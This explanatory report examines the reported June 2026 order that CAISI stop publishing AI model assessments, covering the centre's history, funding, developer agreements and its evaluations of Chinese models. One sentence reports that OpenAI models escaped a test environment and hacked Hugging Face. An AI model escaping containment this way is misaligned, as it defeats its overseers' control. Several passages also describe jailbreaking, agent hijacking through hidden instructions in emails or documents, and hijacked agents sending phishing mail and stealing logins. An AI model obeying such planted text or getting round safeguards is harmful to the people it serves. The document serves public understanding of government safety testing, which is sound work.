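# Why the White House Told CAISI to Stop Publishing AI Model Assessments

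## How the US government tests AI models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests artificial intelligence models for the US government. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement and standards agency within the Department of Commerce. CAISI tests American and foreign models, some of them before their public release. In June 2026, Trump administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models and did not fully explain why in public. Explaining the decision requires knowing what the tests reveal, on what terms companies submit to them, and how far CAISI depends on the officials above it.

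### What an evaluation measures

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. Most are large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and code. Companies increasingly run them as agents, programs that pursue a task over many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Engineers train these models rather than program each ability, so they have to test a model to find out what it can do. An evaluation, or assessment, is a structured test of a model's abilities. It may or may not lead to a published report.

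The cheapest form is the automated benchmark, a fixed set of problems with software that gives them to the model and scores the answers. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* acknowledged in early 2026 that consistent practices for making such tests valid and repeatable were only beginning to emerge. CAISI researchers have also studied how AI agents try to cheat on standard tests. Some evaluations also involve people, for instance by comparing how well they do a task with and without the model's help. Researchers call the difference "uplift".

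At a March 2026 briefing for its advisory committee, NIST (2026) described CAISI's testing. Staff run automated tests of general ability in software engineering, reasoning and mathematics. They also assess models for cyber, chemical and biological abilities that are "dual-use", meaning that both legitimate users and attackers can benefit from them. They evaluate new Chinese models quickly and test how well AI agents resist attack.

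NIST's recruitment page for the office, *Careers at CAISSI*, has more detail on the dangerous abilities (CAISI became CAISSI in autumn 2026). The cyber team checks whether a model can find software vulnerabilities, write code to exploit them, and automate the steps of an operation. The chemical and biological team looks at how well models predict and design biological molecules, a skill that could help produce a medicine or a toxin.

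Testers separately evaluate a model's safeguards, the training and filters that developers use to stop it from helping with harmful tasks. In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and look for "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to do what its safeguards forbid. Attackers can also hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in an email or document that it will read. To study hijacking, CAISI built a replica of Google's office software and had language models fill it with thousands of realistic files. It then wrote a program that develops attacks through evolutionary search, keeping and varying the ones that work, and measured how much effort it took to break each model. NIST reported that fixed security benchmarks often overestimate how well a model resists an attacker who adapts.

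Government testers ask for a model's filters to be turned off when they want to measure what it can do, rather than how well its safeguards work. If a filter blocks every question about hacking, the test reveals almost nothing about the model's hacking skill. The UK's AI Security Institute, CAISI's counterpart, tested seven models without these filters in 122 runs on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Staff switched off the developers' cyber filters and allowed internet access to see what a capable human attacker might get out of the models. The institute noted that the public does not receive the models in this condition. A high score on such a test therefore describes the model's underlying ability, and someone using the released product may get much less.

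### Testing before release and after it

Testing before release, or pre-deployment evaluation, depends on the developer because only the developer has the model. It lets the company fix weaknesses before release and lets the government learn of new abilities before criminals or foreign states can use them. The drawback is that testers handle a product the company is still keeping secret from competitors.

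After a model's release, how much CAISI depends on the developer varies with the kind of model. The developer of an open-weight model has published its numerical parameters, so anyone can download and test it without asking. CAISI can do this with Chinese models whose makers would never sign an agreement with it, though it needs computers to run them on. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews*, NIST has sought companies that could host open-weight models for CAISI's evaluations. Most leading American models stay on their developers' servers, and the terms of service can forbid the probing that a security test requires, in which case CAISI needs a waiver.

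Unlike a report on an open Chinese model, a published report on an unreleased American model may well reveal an American company's confidential information.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute. President Biden's administration set it up within NIST after his October 2023 executive order on AI, to develop tests and guidelines and address the risks of advanced systems. President Trump rescinded that order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, but the institute remained in place.

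On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it. Lutnick complained, in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The word "safety" went from the name and "innovation" came in. Much of the technical work stayed. Lutnick made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in the government for testing, and gave it these tasks:

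- to develop guidelines for securing AI systems and help industry write voluntary standards;
- to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead "unclassified evaluations" of abilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks, biosecurity and chemical weapons;
- to compare American systems with those of adversaries, and follow the spread of foreign AI;
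- to look for backdoors and other hidden malicious behaviour in adversaries' systems;
- to coordinate with other agencies, including the Department of Defense and the intelligence community, on methods and on the evaluations themselves;
- to oppose foreign regulation that the administration considers burdensome.

None of these tasks requires CAISI to publish what it finds about a model. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 did include an instruction, which NIST listed for its advisers, to publish evaluations, "as appropriate", of Chinese frontier models for their alignment with Communist Party talking points and censorship. CAISI's reporting on models was therefore mostly a matter of habit and discretion.

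The autumn 2026 renaming changed less. The office became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, in line with President Trump's preferred term for AI. The mission on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page is nearly word for word the one Lutnick announced, with "SI" in place of "AI". The older name, CAISI, appears in most of the record.

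### Money and powers

CAISI reports directly to the director of NIST, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms. After several leadership changes at CAISI in 2026, the NIST director also became its acting head.

CAISI's budget is small. For fiscal 2026, Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion, including at least $55 million for AI research and measurement, with "up to $10,000,000" of that for CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*. CAISI's share is about half of one percent of NIST's money. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from the news site Transformer, puts CAISI's funding for the year at about $15 million because it also counts a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. It puts the British institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's, and its staff at more than three times.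 ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), by Garance Burke of the Associated Press, counts only the $10 million from Congress and puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's.

The administration wanted CAISI to grow. *NIST Budget Update*, by NIST budget officials Gates and Szakal (2026), showed a request to raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027. *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a House Science Committee hearing paper from July, gives the total as $27 million. It also shows that the request, which dates from April 2026, included $5 million for "research and publishing of evaluations of frontier models", with the aim of promoting AI that "protects free speech and American values". The administration was thus asking Congress to pay for more published evaluations two months before officials told CAISI to stop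 publishing. Something probably changed the administration's position that spring, unless the people who wrote the budget and the people who gave the order had never agreed.

CAISI cannot require developers to submit their models for testing, or stop them from releasing a model it has found deficient. Burke contrasted this with car safety, where federal officials crash-test vehicles, publish the data and set national standards. President Trump kept the voluntary approach in Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Its section on frontier models authorises no mandatory licence or clearance before release.

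CAISI also has little protection from its superiors. Congress has funded it, but as Transformer pointed out, no statute defines its responsibilities, and nobody in the government or the companies is legally required to follow its advice. Bills before Congress in 2026 would have written its role into law. Without such a law, officials can narrow CAISI's work just by instructing it to do less.

### The agreements with developers

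CAISI cannot demand models, so it relies on agreements with developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first two, both memoranda of understanding, on 29 August 2024, when CAISI was still called the AI Safety Institute. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release, do joint research on risks and how to reduce them, and suggest safety improvements in cooperation with its British counterpart. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the memoranda as not legally binding.

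By March 2026, the terms NIST listed for such memoranda included privileged access to models before and after deployment, and waivers of the terms of service so that testers could jailbreak models and probe their security. They also included confidential sharing of results, which developers could use to strengthen their safeguards. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing or cover other frontier companies.

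CAISI filled much of that second gap on 5 May 2026, when it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, though the Commerce Department later removed the details from its website. A spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under updated memoranda (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). CAISI therefore had agreements with five companies. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, it had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models.

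NIST also said in the May announcement that developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, and that the agreements support testing in classified environments. Classified testing is useful because weapons scientists and intelligence officers, who can judge whether a model's answer would help an enemy, often cannot put their questions in an unclassified document. But Lutnick had assigned CAISI the lead on unclassified evaluations, and NIST did not say in the announcement who would lead the classified ones.

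CAISI works with the security agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). CAISI's predecessor chaired the taskforce when it was created in November 2024, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The founding members came from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health, and ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories took part. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were participating. They pool their experts and computing equipment, develop tests together, and run joint exercises on subjects from nuclear security to critical infrastructure.

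According to NIST's March briefing, one of the taskforce's goals was to distribute findings to partners in the national security community. CAISI could therefore inform the government without publishing its findings. An order to stop publishing would cut off outside readers, such as companies and researchers, but would still allow this internal sharing.

### The other agencies

CAISI shares this field with larger and more powerful bodies, several of which received new duties in Executive Order 14409:

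- **The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD)** is the White House office for cybersecurity policy, under Sean Cairncross.
- **The Treasury**, the finance department, has the job of forming a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities and shares the lead on the order's plans for frontier models.
- **The National Security Agency (NSA)**, the military's electronic intelligence agency, decides through its director which models have cyber abilities strong enough to count as "covered frontier models".
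- **The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA)**, part of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks and helps the operators of critical infrastructure to protect theirs.
- **The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)**, CAISI's neighbour in the Commerce Department, administers export controls, with a 2026 budget that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation put at $235 million.

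## What the June 2026 directive said and what is known of it

On 9 June 2026, a week after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, Amrith Ramkumar reported in *The Wall Street Journal* that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models ("White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow"). Nobody has published the text of the directive, and it is unclear whether officials ever put it in writing. Almost everything publicly known about its content comes from Ramkumar's article and other outlets' accounts of that article.

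### The Wall Street Journal report

The fullest of those accounts, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, describes an instruction to pause public reports on CAISI's model reviews while agencies carried out the Executive Order. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among the officials who gave the instruction. CAISI would continue to evaluate models internally and work with other agencies.

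Ramkumar described the directive in the context of growing concern that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. One of these models was Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic at first gave it only to a limited group of companies and organisations, which used it to look for security vulnerabilities. It released a public version with more guardrails in the week of Ramkumar's report. Concern about misuse is a plausible motive for the directive, but Gizmodo's account quotes no official giving it as the reason.

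Ramkumar did not name his sources. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026), a summary for the technology news site DIGITIMES, attributed the report to "multiple people familiar with the matter". Some of Ramkumar's sources also said officials had complained that the Executive Order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing. People who dislike a decision have a motive to leak it and describe it harshly, so the exact wording deserves some caution.

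The later accounts add little confirmation because they rely on the same *Journal* article. Gizmodo and DIGITIMES both summarised it, and Senator Budd's office (2026) cited it in a letter of 26 June that asked Cairncross to let CAISI publish where possible. None of them names the other officials who gave the directive, the person at CAISI who received it, or the day it was given. Officials probably gave it around 2 June, when the order was signed, since they tied the pause to the order.

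The White House did not dispute the story, but did not confirm it either. Its spokeswoman Liz Huston told the *Journal* that carrying out the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort, with numerous agencies contributing to its success". She did not say who made the decision or why, which reports it covered, or when CAISI could start publishing again.

Neither the White House nor CAISI immediately answered Gizmodo's request for comment. In November the White House also didn't answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre, according to Garance Burke's AP story, which ABC News carried. It pointed instead to the president's new Super Intelligence Force and to a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from his science advisers. The administration is not known to have denied telling CAISI to stop publishing, though it had several easy chances to do so.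 That makes the core of Ramkumar's report likely to be true, but does little to settle the details.

### Cairncross's authority over CAISI

Cairncross is a former Republican political operative who took over the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) in August 2025, as Cybersecurity Dive noted. He is a lawyer and was previously chief operating officer of the Republican National Committee. In Trump's first term he ran the Millennium Challenge Corporation, a US foreign aid agency.

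Congress created ONCD in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2021. The act makes its director the president's principal adviser on cybersecurity policy and strategy, and has the director coordinate how agencies carry them out. It does not change the authority of department heads, so it gives the director no power to command a unit of the Commerce Department. CAISI's formal superiors are the NIST director and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and NIST does not list ONCD among the bodies CAISI coordinates with.

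These limits probably gave CAISI little protection. A White House official can pass on the president's wishes, and Lutnick can order CAISI to do what the White House requests. Cairncross was also not the only official who gave the directive. If Lutnick or the head of NIST was another, the instruction came through the normal chain of command and Cairncross's own powers hardly matter. Even if neither was involved, CAISI's managers were free to comply with a request, because no statute required them to publish.

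They were also in a weak position to refuse. Burke reported that the administration hired a director for CAISI in April 2026 and fired him within days, and that his replacement resigned after a few months. Whoever ran CAISI in June had seen how quickly a director could lose the job. Two former government officials later told Burke that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which the story does not name. If White House officials were still seeking informal reports in the autumn, they may well have relied on informal pressure in June too.

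### Testing and publishing since June

CAISI continued to test models after it was told to stop publishing its assessments. It finished an assessment of a Chinese model on 8 July, a month after Ramkumar's report. On 1 October Cairncross himself spoke of collaboration with the centre "to do evaluation and testing on these models", Starks (2026) reported in *National cyber director* for the news site CyberScoop. Cairncross said this included work on guardrails and sandboxing (running a model in a closed environment).

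CAISI did not stop publishing altogether either. By early December 2026, NIST listed five new items from the centre since the directive:

| Date | Publication | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | Assessment of GLM-5.2 | An open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai |
| 23 July, updated 12 August | Preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, with the UK's AI Security Institute | The cyber abilities of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI |
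| After 14 August | Item on GLM-5.3 | A later model from Z.ai |
| Autumn | *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* | Guidance on preparing for incidents and responding to them |
| Autumn | Draft *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, open for comment until 22 February 2027 | Methods for measuring how much a model helps its users |

The last three items on the list have no date. The one about GLM-5.3 must have come after Z.ai released the model on 14 August. The other two are documents on methods, and they use the centre's new name.

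Burke's story of 8 November was therefore too broad in saying that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". The documents on methods may have come out after the story, but the two July assessments had been public for more than three months. Further down, Burke wrote more narrowly that the centre had stopped making public its reports on how safely "certain AI systems" were performing, which fits the record better.

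The July assessments were substantial. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) runs to 21 pages. According to NIST's summary, *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged the model probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June. It was similar in overall ability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and in cyber tasks to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. CAISI also found that the model's safeguards let it help develop cyber exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American comparison models.

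The second assessment, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), has more detail on hacking. Testers gave the model 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measured how far it got towards a working attack on each. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2. It never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable models reached that stage in 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

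The testers also ran the models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts. The leading American models, tested with their safeguards switched off, averaged 28.5 steps. So six weeks after the *Journal*'s report, CAISI was still publishing some information about the hacking abilities of American models, but only for comparison with a Chinese model.

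Other parts of NIST were still publishing on AI testing. *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026), from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), describes a July programme in which developers volunteer their models for tests on data the models have not seen. The first tasks are image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. In August, NIST released a draft guide to help organisations design their own evaluations, as ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) reported. Neither targets the dangerous abilities that CAISI studies, so officials worried about those abilities had little reason to stop either project.

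### American and Chinese models

Since the directive, every model that CAISI has visibly assessed in its own right has been Chinese. The simplest explanation is that officials meant to stop only reports on American models. Hsiao described the halt as concerning the capabilities of "leading" models, which would fit this explanation because CAISI's results put American models ahead. The companies that make those models also give CAISI confidential access, and CAISI did not need such access to test GLM-5.2.

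The Executive Order's new arrangements may also have allowed CAISI's reports on Chinese models. The White House excluded open-weight models from its voluntary security testing, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). GLM-5.2 was an open-weight model, and Moonshot AI planned to release Kimi K3's weights within days of the assessment. CAISI could report on both without publishing anything developers had given it under the new framework.

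One problem with this explanation is that all the model assessments on NIST's list since Lutnick renamed the office in June 2025 are of Chinese models. If the directive covered only American models, officials ordered CAISI to stop something it had not visibly done for a year. They may have been acting in advance, since reports on American models could have been in preparation. CAISI had tested unreleased American models, and the administration's April budget request included money for publishing evaluations of frontier models.

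The directive may also have originally covered all models, with officials later making an exception for Chinese ones. In his letter, Senator Budd complained about the loss of CAISI's public work on Chinese models, which suggests that his office understood the halt to include them. CAISI finished its GLM-5.2 assessment and published it nine days later, three weeks after the letter. These dates are consistent with officials changing their minds or clearing each report separately, but they don't prove either. The July releases rule out a complete halt that lasted all summer.

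### A pause without an end date

The accounts of the *Journal*'s report differ on how final the directive was. Gizmodo used both "pause" and "stop publishing", Hsiao wrote "stop", and Budd's letter used "cease". Only Gizmodo mentioned a limit, reporting that the pause would last while agencies implemented the Executive Order.

The order set a 60-day deadline, ending on 1 August, for the voluntary framework under which developers give the government early access to their most capable models. The White House finalised the framework in August without releasing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. If implementing the order meant finishing the framework, the pause should have ended that month and CAISI should have been free to publish again.

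Administration officials still did not treat the work as finished. On 4 August, three days after the deadline, Cairncross told the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas that the administration was working with industry as it implemented the order, according to CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* (2026). The order also tells agencies to "develop and maintain" a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. Because maintaining a process has no natural end, officials could continue the pause for years and still accurately say they were implementing the order.

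No official is known to have announced an end to the pause. Burke wrote that Congress began asking in August why CAISI had stopped releasing its reports, though Budd had already raised the matter in June. Writing in November, Burke still treated the halt as current. By early December, four months after the deadline, NIST's list had no separate assessment of an American model.

That absence is only limited evidence that the order is still in force, because the list had no such assessment in the year before the directive either. CAISI may still be under orders not to publish on American models, or it may have returned to its earlier practice of not publishing on them. There is no evidence of a permanent ban. The record supports at most a pause that officials described as temporary and that nobody has publicly ended.

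### Cairncross's public remarks

Cairncross is not known to have explained the directive in public, but he has spoken often about AI security, and his statements give some idea of how he thinks about it.

In February 2026, he said ONCD was writing a policy framework to build security into American AI systems, according to Washington Technology's *White House cyber shop is crafting AI security policy framework* (2026). At an event of the McCrary Institute, a cybersecurity research centre, he argued that companies should see security as helping them expand AI quickly, not as a barrier to innovation.

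By the end of April his office was discussing who should test models. It held two meetings about the security concerns that Mythos and other advanced models had raised, one with technology and cybersecurity companies and one with trade groups. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that ONCD was also considering a framework in which the Pentagon would lead safety testing of models for federal, state and local governments. ONCD was therefore considering a leading role for another agency at least a month before the directive.

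At Black Hat in August, Cairncross acknowledged "specific security concerns" about AI and said that industry had been sensitive to them. In July, OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. He said formal regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours, and he wanted "a flexible, adaptable structure that enables information sharing between industry and government". His proposal is compatible with the directive, because companies and agencies can share information without telling outside researchers or the public. He did not say that the public should be excluded, and CyberScoop's article does not mention CAISI's reports.

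A remark Cairncross made in September comes closer to a reason for secrecy. He said the United States and its allies were "buying time for our systems to become more secure", according to CyberScoop's *Governments ‘buying time’ in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says*. Someone with that view might want to hold back findings about a model's hacking skills until defenders have repaired their systems. But Cairncross was speaking about AI's advance in general, so applying his remark to CAISI's reports is guesswork.

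Cairncross brought up the centre himself on 1 October, at an event hosted by *The Washington Post*. He praised the cooperation on testing, but warned that once a government gets directly involved, it tends to want to "adjust the dials directly", a habit that is hard to reverse. Starks reported this as a warning that regulation could slow innovation. Cairncross also urged AI companies to protect their systems against China, whose developers, he said, rely heavily on distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. That concern is a weaker reason to withhold test scores than to guard the technology, because the scores would not give a competitor the outputs needed for distillation. Starks's article does not mention the directive or the secrecy of test results.

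ONCD has been more open about withholding information on the voluntary framework. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for records about it under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. ONCD later sent the group a letter declining to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The letter concerned the testing rules, not CAISI's findings, but it came from the office of an official who had told CAISI to stop publishing.

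## What CAISI had published and who used it

By June 2026, CAISI had published only three reports on named models since Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025. Some accounts of the directive suggest it had published far more. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), for example, credited it with more than 40 published evaluations. NIST had said in May that CAISI had completed that many, not that it had published them.

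Those three reports may not be among the 40. NIST wrote that CAISI had completed more than 40 "such evaluations" right after describing the tests that CAISI's agreements with developers allow. All three reports assess Chinese models, which CAISI could download without an agreement. If NIST meant only tests done under the agreements, CAISI had published none of the evaluations in the count. NIST did not list the evaluations or explain whether two tests of the same model count twice or whether the total includes work done when CAISI was still the AI Safety Institute.

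### The public reports

| Published | Chinese models assessed | American comparison models |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss; Anthropic's Opus 4 |
| 12 December 2025 | Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking | OpenAI's GPT-5 and gpt-oss; Anthropic's Opus 4 |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek's V4 Pro | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini; Anthropic's Opus 4.6 |

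The December report has its own page but does not appear in NIST's list of CAISI publications, so the true number may be slightly higher than three.

CAISI's publication dates show no obvious interruption. Its next report, on GLM-5.2, came 11 weeks after the one on V4 Pro, and the earlier gaps were 10 and 20 weeks. In the six months after the directive, CAISI published at least two assessments of Chinese models, compared with three in the year before it. If the public lost any reports, they were probably on American models.

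In late 2024 the AI Safety Institute and its UK counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release, and published the results afterwards. The institutes could therefore rely on voluntary access to unreleased models and still publish at least some of their findings.

### The 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek

DeepSeek is a Chinese company whose R1 model attracted worldwide attention in January 2025. CAISI compared three of its models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Some were public and others were private tests that CAISI had built with universities and other federal agencies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives the main results:

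- **Ability.** The best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. In software engineering and cyber tasks it solved over 20 percent more of them.
- **Cost.** One American model cost 35 percent less on average than V3.1 to reach a similar level on 13 performance benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified it as GPT-5 mini.
- **Hijacking.** Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model, were on average 12 times as likely as those running on leading American models to follow an attacker's hidden instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.
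- **Jailbreaking.** With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, against 8 percent for the American models.
- **Political content.** DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

The gap in ability depended heavily on the subject. In CAISI's December report on Kimi K2 Thinking, V3.1 scored within about a point of the best American model on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge. On Cybench, a set of hacking problems, V3.1 solved 40 percent and GPT-5 solved 73.5 percent.

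CAISI's researchers cautioned that their findings were preliminary and applied only to the areas they had tested, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. Lutnick was less careful, saying the report showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The test scores support a warning about DeepSeek's security at the time, but they are weak evidence about foreign AI in general, since CAISI tested one company's models.

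The December report was shorter but similar in style. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on V3.1. When asked politically sensitive questions, the model agreed with about 26 percent of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7 percent in English, so a company that tested it only in English would have missed most of the censorship.

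### The 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

The report of 1 May 2026 was the last that CAISI published before the directive. It compared V4 Pro with three American models on nine benchmarks in five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Six of the nine show the pattern:

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
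|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve difficult hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another language | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix real software faults | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Solve abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | no score | 46% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
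| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Solve competition mathematics problems | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |

To combine such results into one number, CAISI (2026) adapted item response theory, a method that exam designers use to estimate both how able students are and how hard the questions are. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

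The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI chose the abilities and difficulties that best fit the observed results, giving each of the five fields equal weight. It then put the abilities on a scale where 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of success.

V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed more than nine times in ten on a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. CAISI drew a trend through the best publicly released models of each country and concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier and roughly level with GPT-5.

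DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI traced the disagreement to the choice of tests. V4 Pro looked competitive on the benchmarks DeepSeek had reported but worse on several others, including PortBench, whose tasks CAISI keeps private. Developers can train a model on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, so scores on a private test are harder to inflate. CAISI had also committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. It checked that it was running the model properly by reproducing DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA-Diamond.

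The Chinese model, V4 Pro, was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53 percent less to 41 percent more. GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model similar enough in price and ability for a fair comparison.

The eight-month estimate has several weak points. A single ability score hides how uneven V4 Pro was. It nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics but solved less than half as many hacking challenges. CAISI estimated the hacking score from only part of the test. It also limited how much text the models could process on each task, and a higher limit might have changed the ranking. The trend left out unreleased American models, so American laboratories may have led Chinese ones by more than eight months. The report has no results on hijacking, safeguards or censorship, so a business could not tell from it whether DeepSeek had fixed the weaknesses CAISI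 found in 2025.

### How much technical detail the reports gave

The May report gives enough detail for specialists to judge the method. It names the benchmarks, settings and agent software, and states how much text each model could process. It describes the hacking test as 285 challenges from a platform that Arizona State University developed. The report includes no solutions, working exploits or prompts that would make a model misbehave. NIST's account of the 2025 evaluation describes what hijacked agents did and how often, but does not reproduce the attacks.

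CAISI was more guarded about biology. In its July report on GLM-5.2, CAISI said that its cyber safeguard test has 30 requests and listed the activities they cover, such as sabotage and evading common defences. It described the biology test in two sentences, without giving the number of questions or their topics. CAISI was thus already withholding the details it considered most sensitive, although an attacker could still use the scores alone to choose a model.

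### The case for publishing

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, made the most detailed case for the reports in a letter on 26 June 2026 to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office. He copied four cabinet-level officials, among others. Budd cited two CAISI publications, the DeepSeek reports of 2025 and 2026. He argued that CAISI had shown the public how Chinese models compare with American ones and had helped businesses and developers avoid unsafe Chinese products, and that published findings help later researchers.

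Budd asked officials to allow publication "to the extent possible". He also praised the NSA's expertise, acknowledged that adversaries might steal American technology, and wanted the NSA and CAISI to work together. Both of his examples were about Chinese models, so Cairncross could have met most of his request without publishing anything about American ones.

OpenAI called for strengthening CAISI the same month, but that is weaker support for publication, because a developer can want a capable government tester and still prefer to keep its own results private.

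#### Comparing Chinese and American models

Policymakers can use an official estimate of China's progress in AI. A member of Congress deciding whether to restrict AI chip exports, for example, would want to know whether Chinese developers are two months behind or eight. CAISI has no product to sell, but it belongs to a department whose secretary promotes American AI.

The reports show little sign that this distorted the results. CAISI reported in May that V4 Pro was often cheaper than its American rival, which was hard to reconcile with Lutnick's message the previous autumn. In July it reported that none of 31 publicly available hijacking attacks had worked on GLM-5.2. Its choice of subjects is more one-sided. The reports cover the failings of Chinese safeguards in much more detail than those of American ones, which appear only as comparisons.

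#### Warning businesses

The 2025 findings on hijacking were a useful warning for businesses. A company that gives an AI agent access to its email needs to know how easily a stranger can take control of the agent. Most companies cannot test this themselves, and suppliers have little reason to publicize bad results.

It is much harder to show that businesses acted on the warning. NIST reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000 percent since January 2025, but that growth came before the report and had prompted the concern. There is no public count of companies that dropped a Chinese model or tightened its permissions because of CAISI. The best-documented users are officials. Lutnick used the DeepSeek results to promote American AI, and Budd used them to defend CAISI.

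#### Sharing methods with researchers

CAISI has also helped other testers by publishing its methods. In early published research on agent hijacking, it tested agents using the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an American model, with AgentDojo, an open-source test from the Swiss university ETH Zurich. AgentDojo places an agent in simulated settings such as a bank or a travel service and checks whether planted instructions can divert it. CAISI has also released its own test sets, including the hacking challenges and a set of mathematics problems.

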